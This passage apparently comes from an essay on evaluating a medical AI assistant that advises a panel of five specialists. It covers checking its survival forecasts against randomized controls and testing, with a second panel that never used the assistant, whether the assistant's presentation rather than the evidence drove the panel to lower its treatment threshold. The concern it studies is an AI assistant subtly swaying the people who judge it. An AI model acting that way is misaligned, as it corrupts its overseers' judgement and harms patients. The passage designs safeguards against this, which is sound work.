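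Even the factual half takes some care to check. A treated patient's survival doesn't show how long the same patient would have lived without treatment, so developers need comparable groups of treated and untreated patients, preferably formed at random. The results may take years, and the assistant may go through many rounds of training in the meantime. If the loop settles on "treat" and doctors follow it, there may be no untreated patients left to compare, so developers would have to keep collecting this evidence deliberately, where ethical. But because the evidence comes from outside the panel, it can show that a forecast was wrong even when the assistant and all five specialists agreed on it.

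For the threshold, the nearest substitute is to ask patients later whether they are glad they were treated. Their answers are useful, but they are another judgement made after the fact, by people the treatment has changed. Freezing the threshold would block good revisions as well as bad ones, such as a revision by a specialist who has learnt how patients live with the side effects.

Developers could combine several of these tests by letting the threshold change only in response to material the panel had approved in advance, then giving the same material, without the assistant, to a second panel of specialists who had never used the assistant. If only the assisted panel lowered its threshold, something other than the material probably caused the change. If both panels lowered it, the assistant's presentation is an unlikely cause, though three months could still be the wrong threshold.
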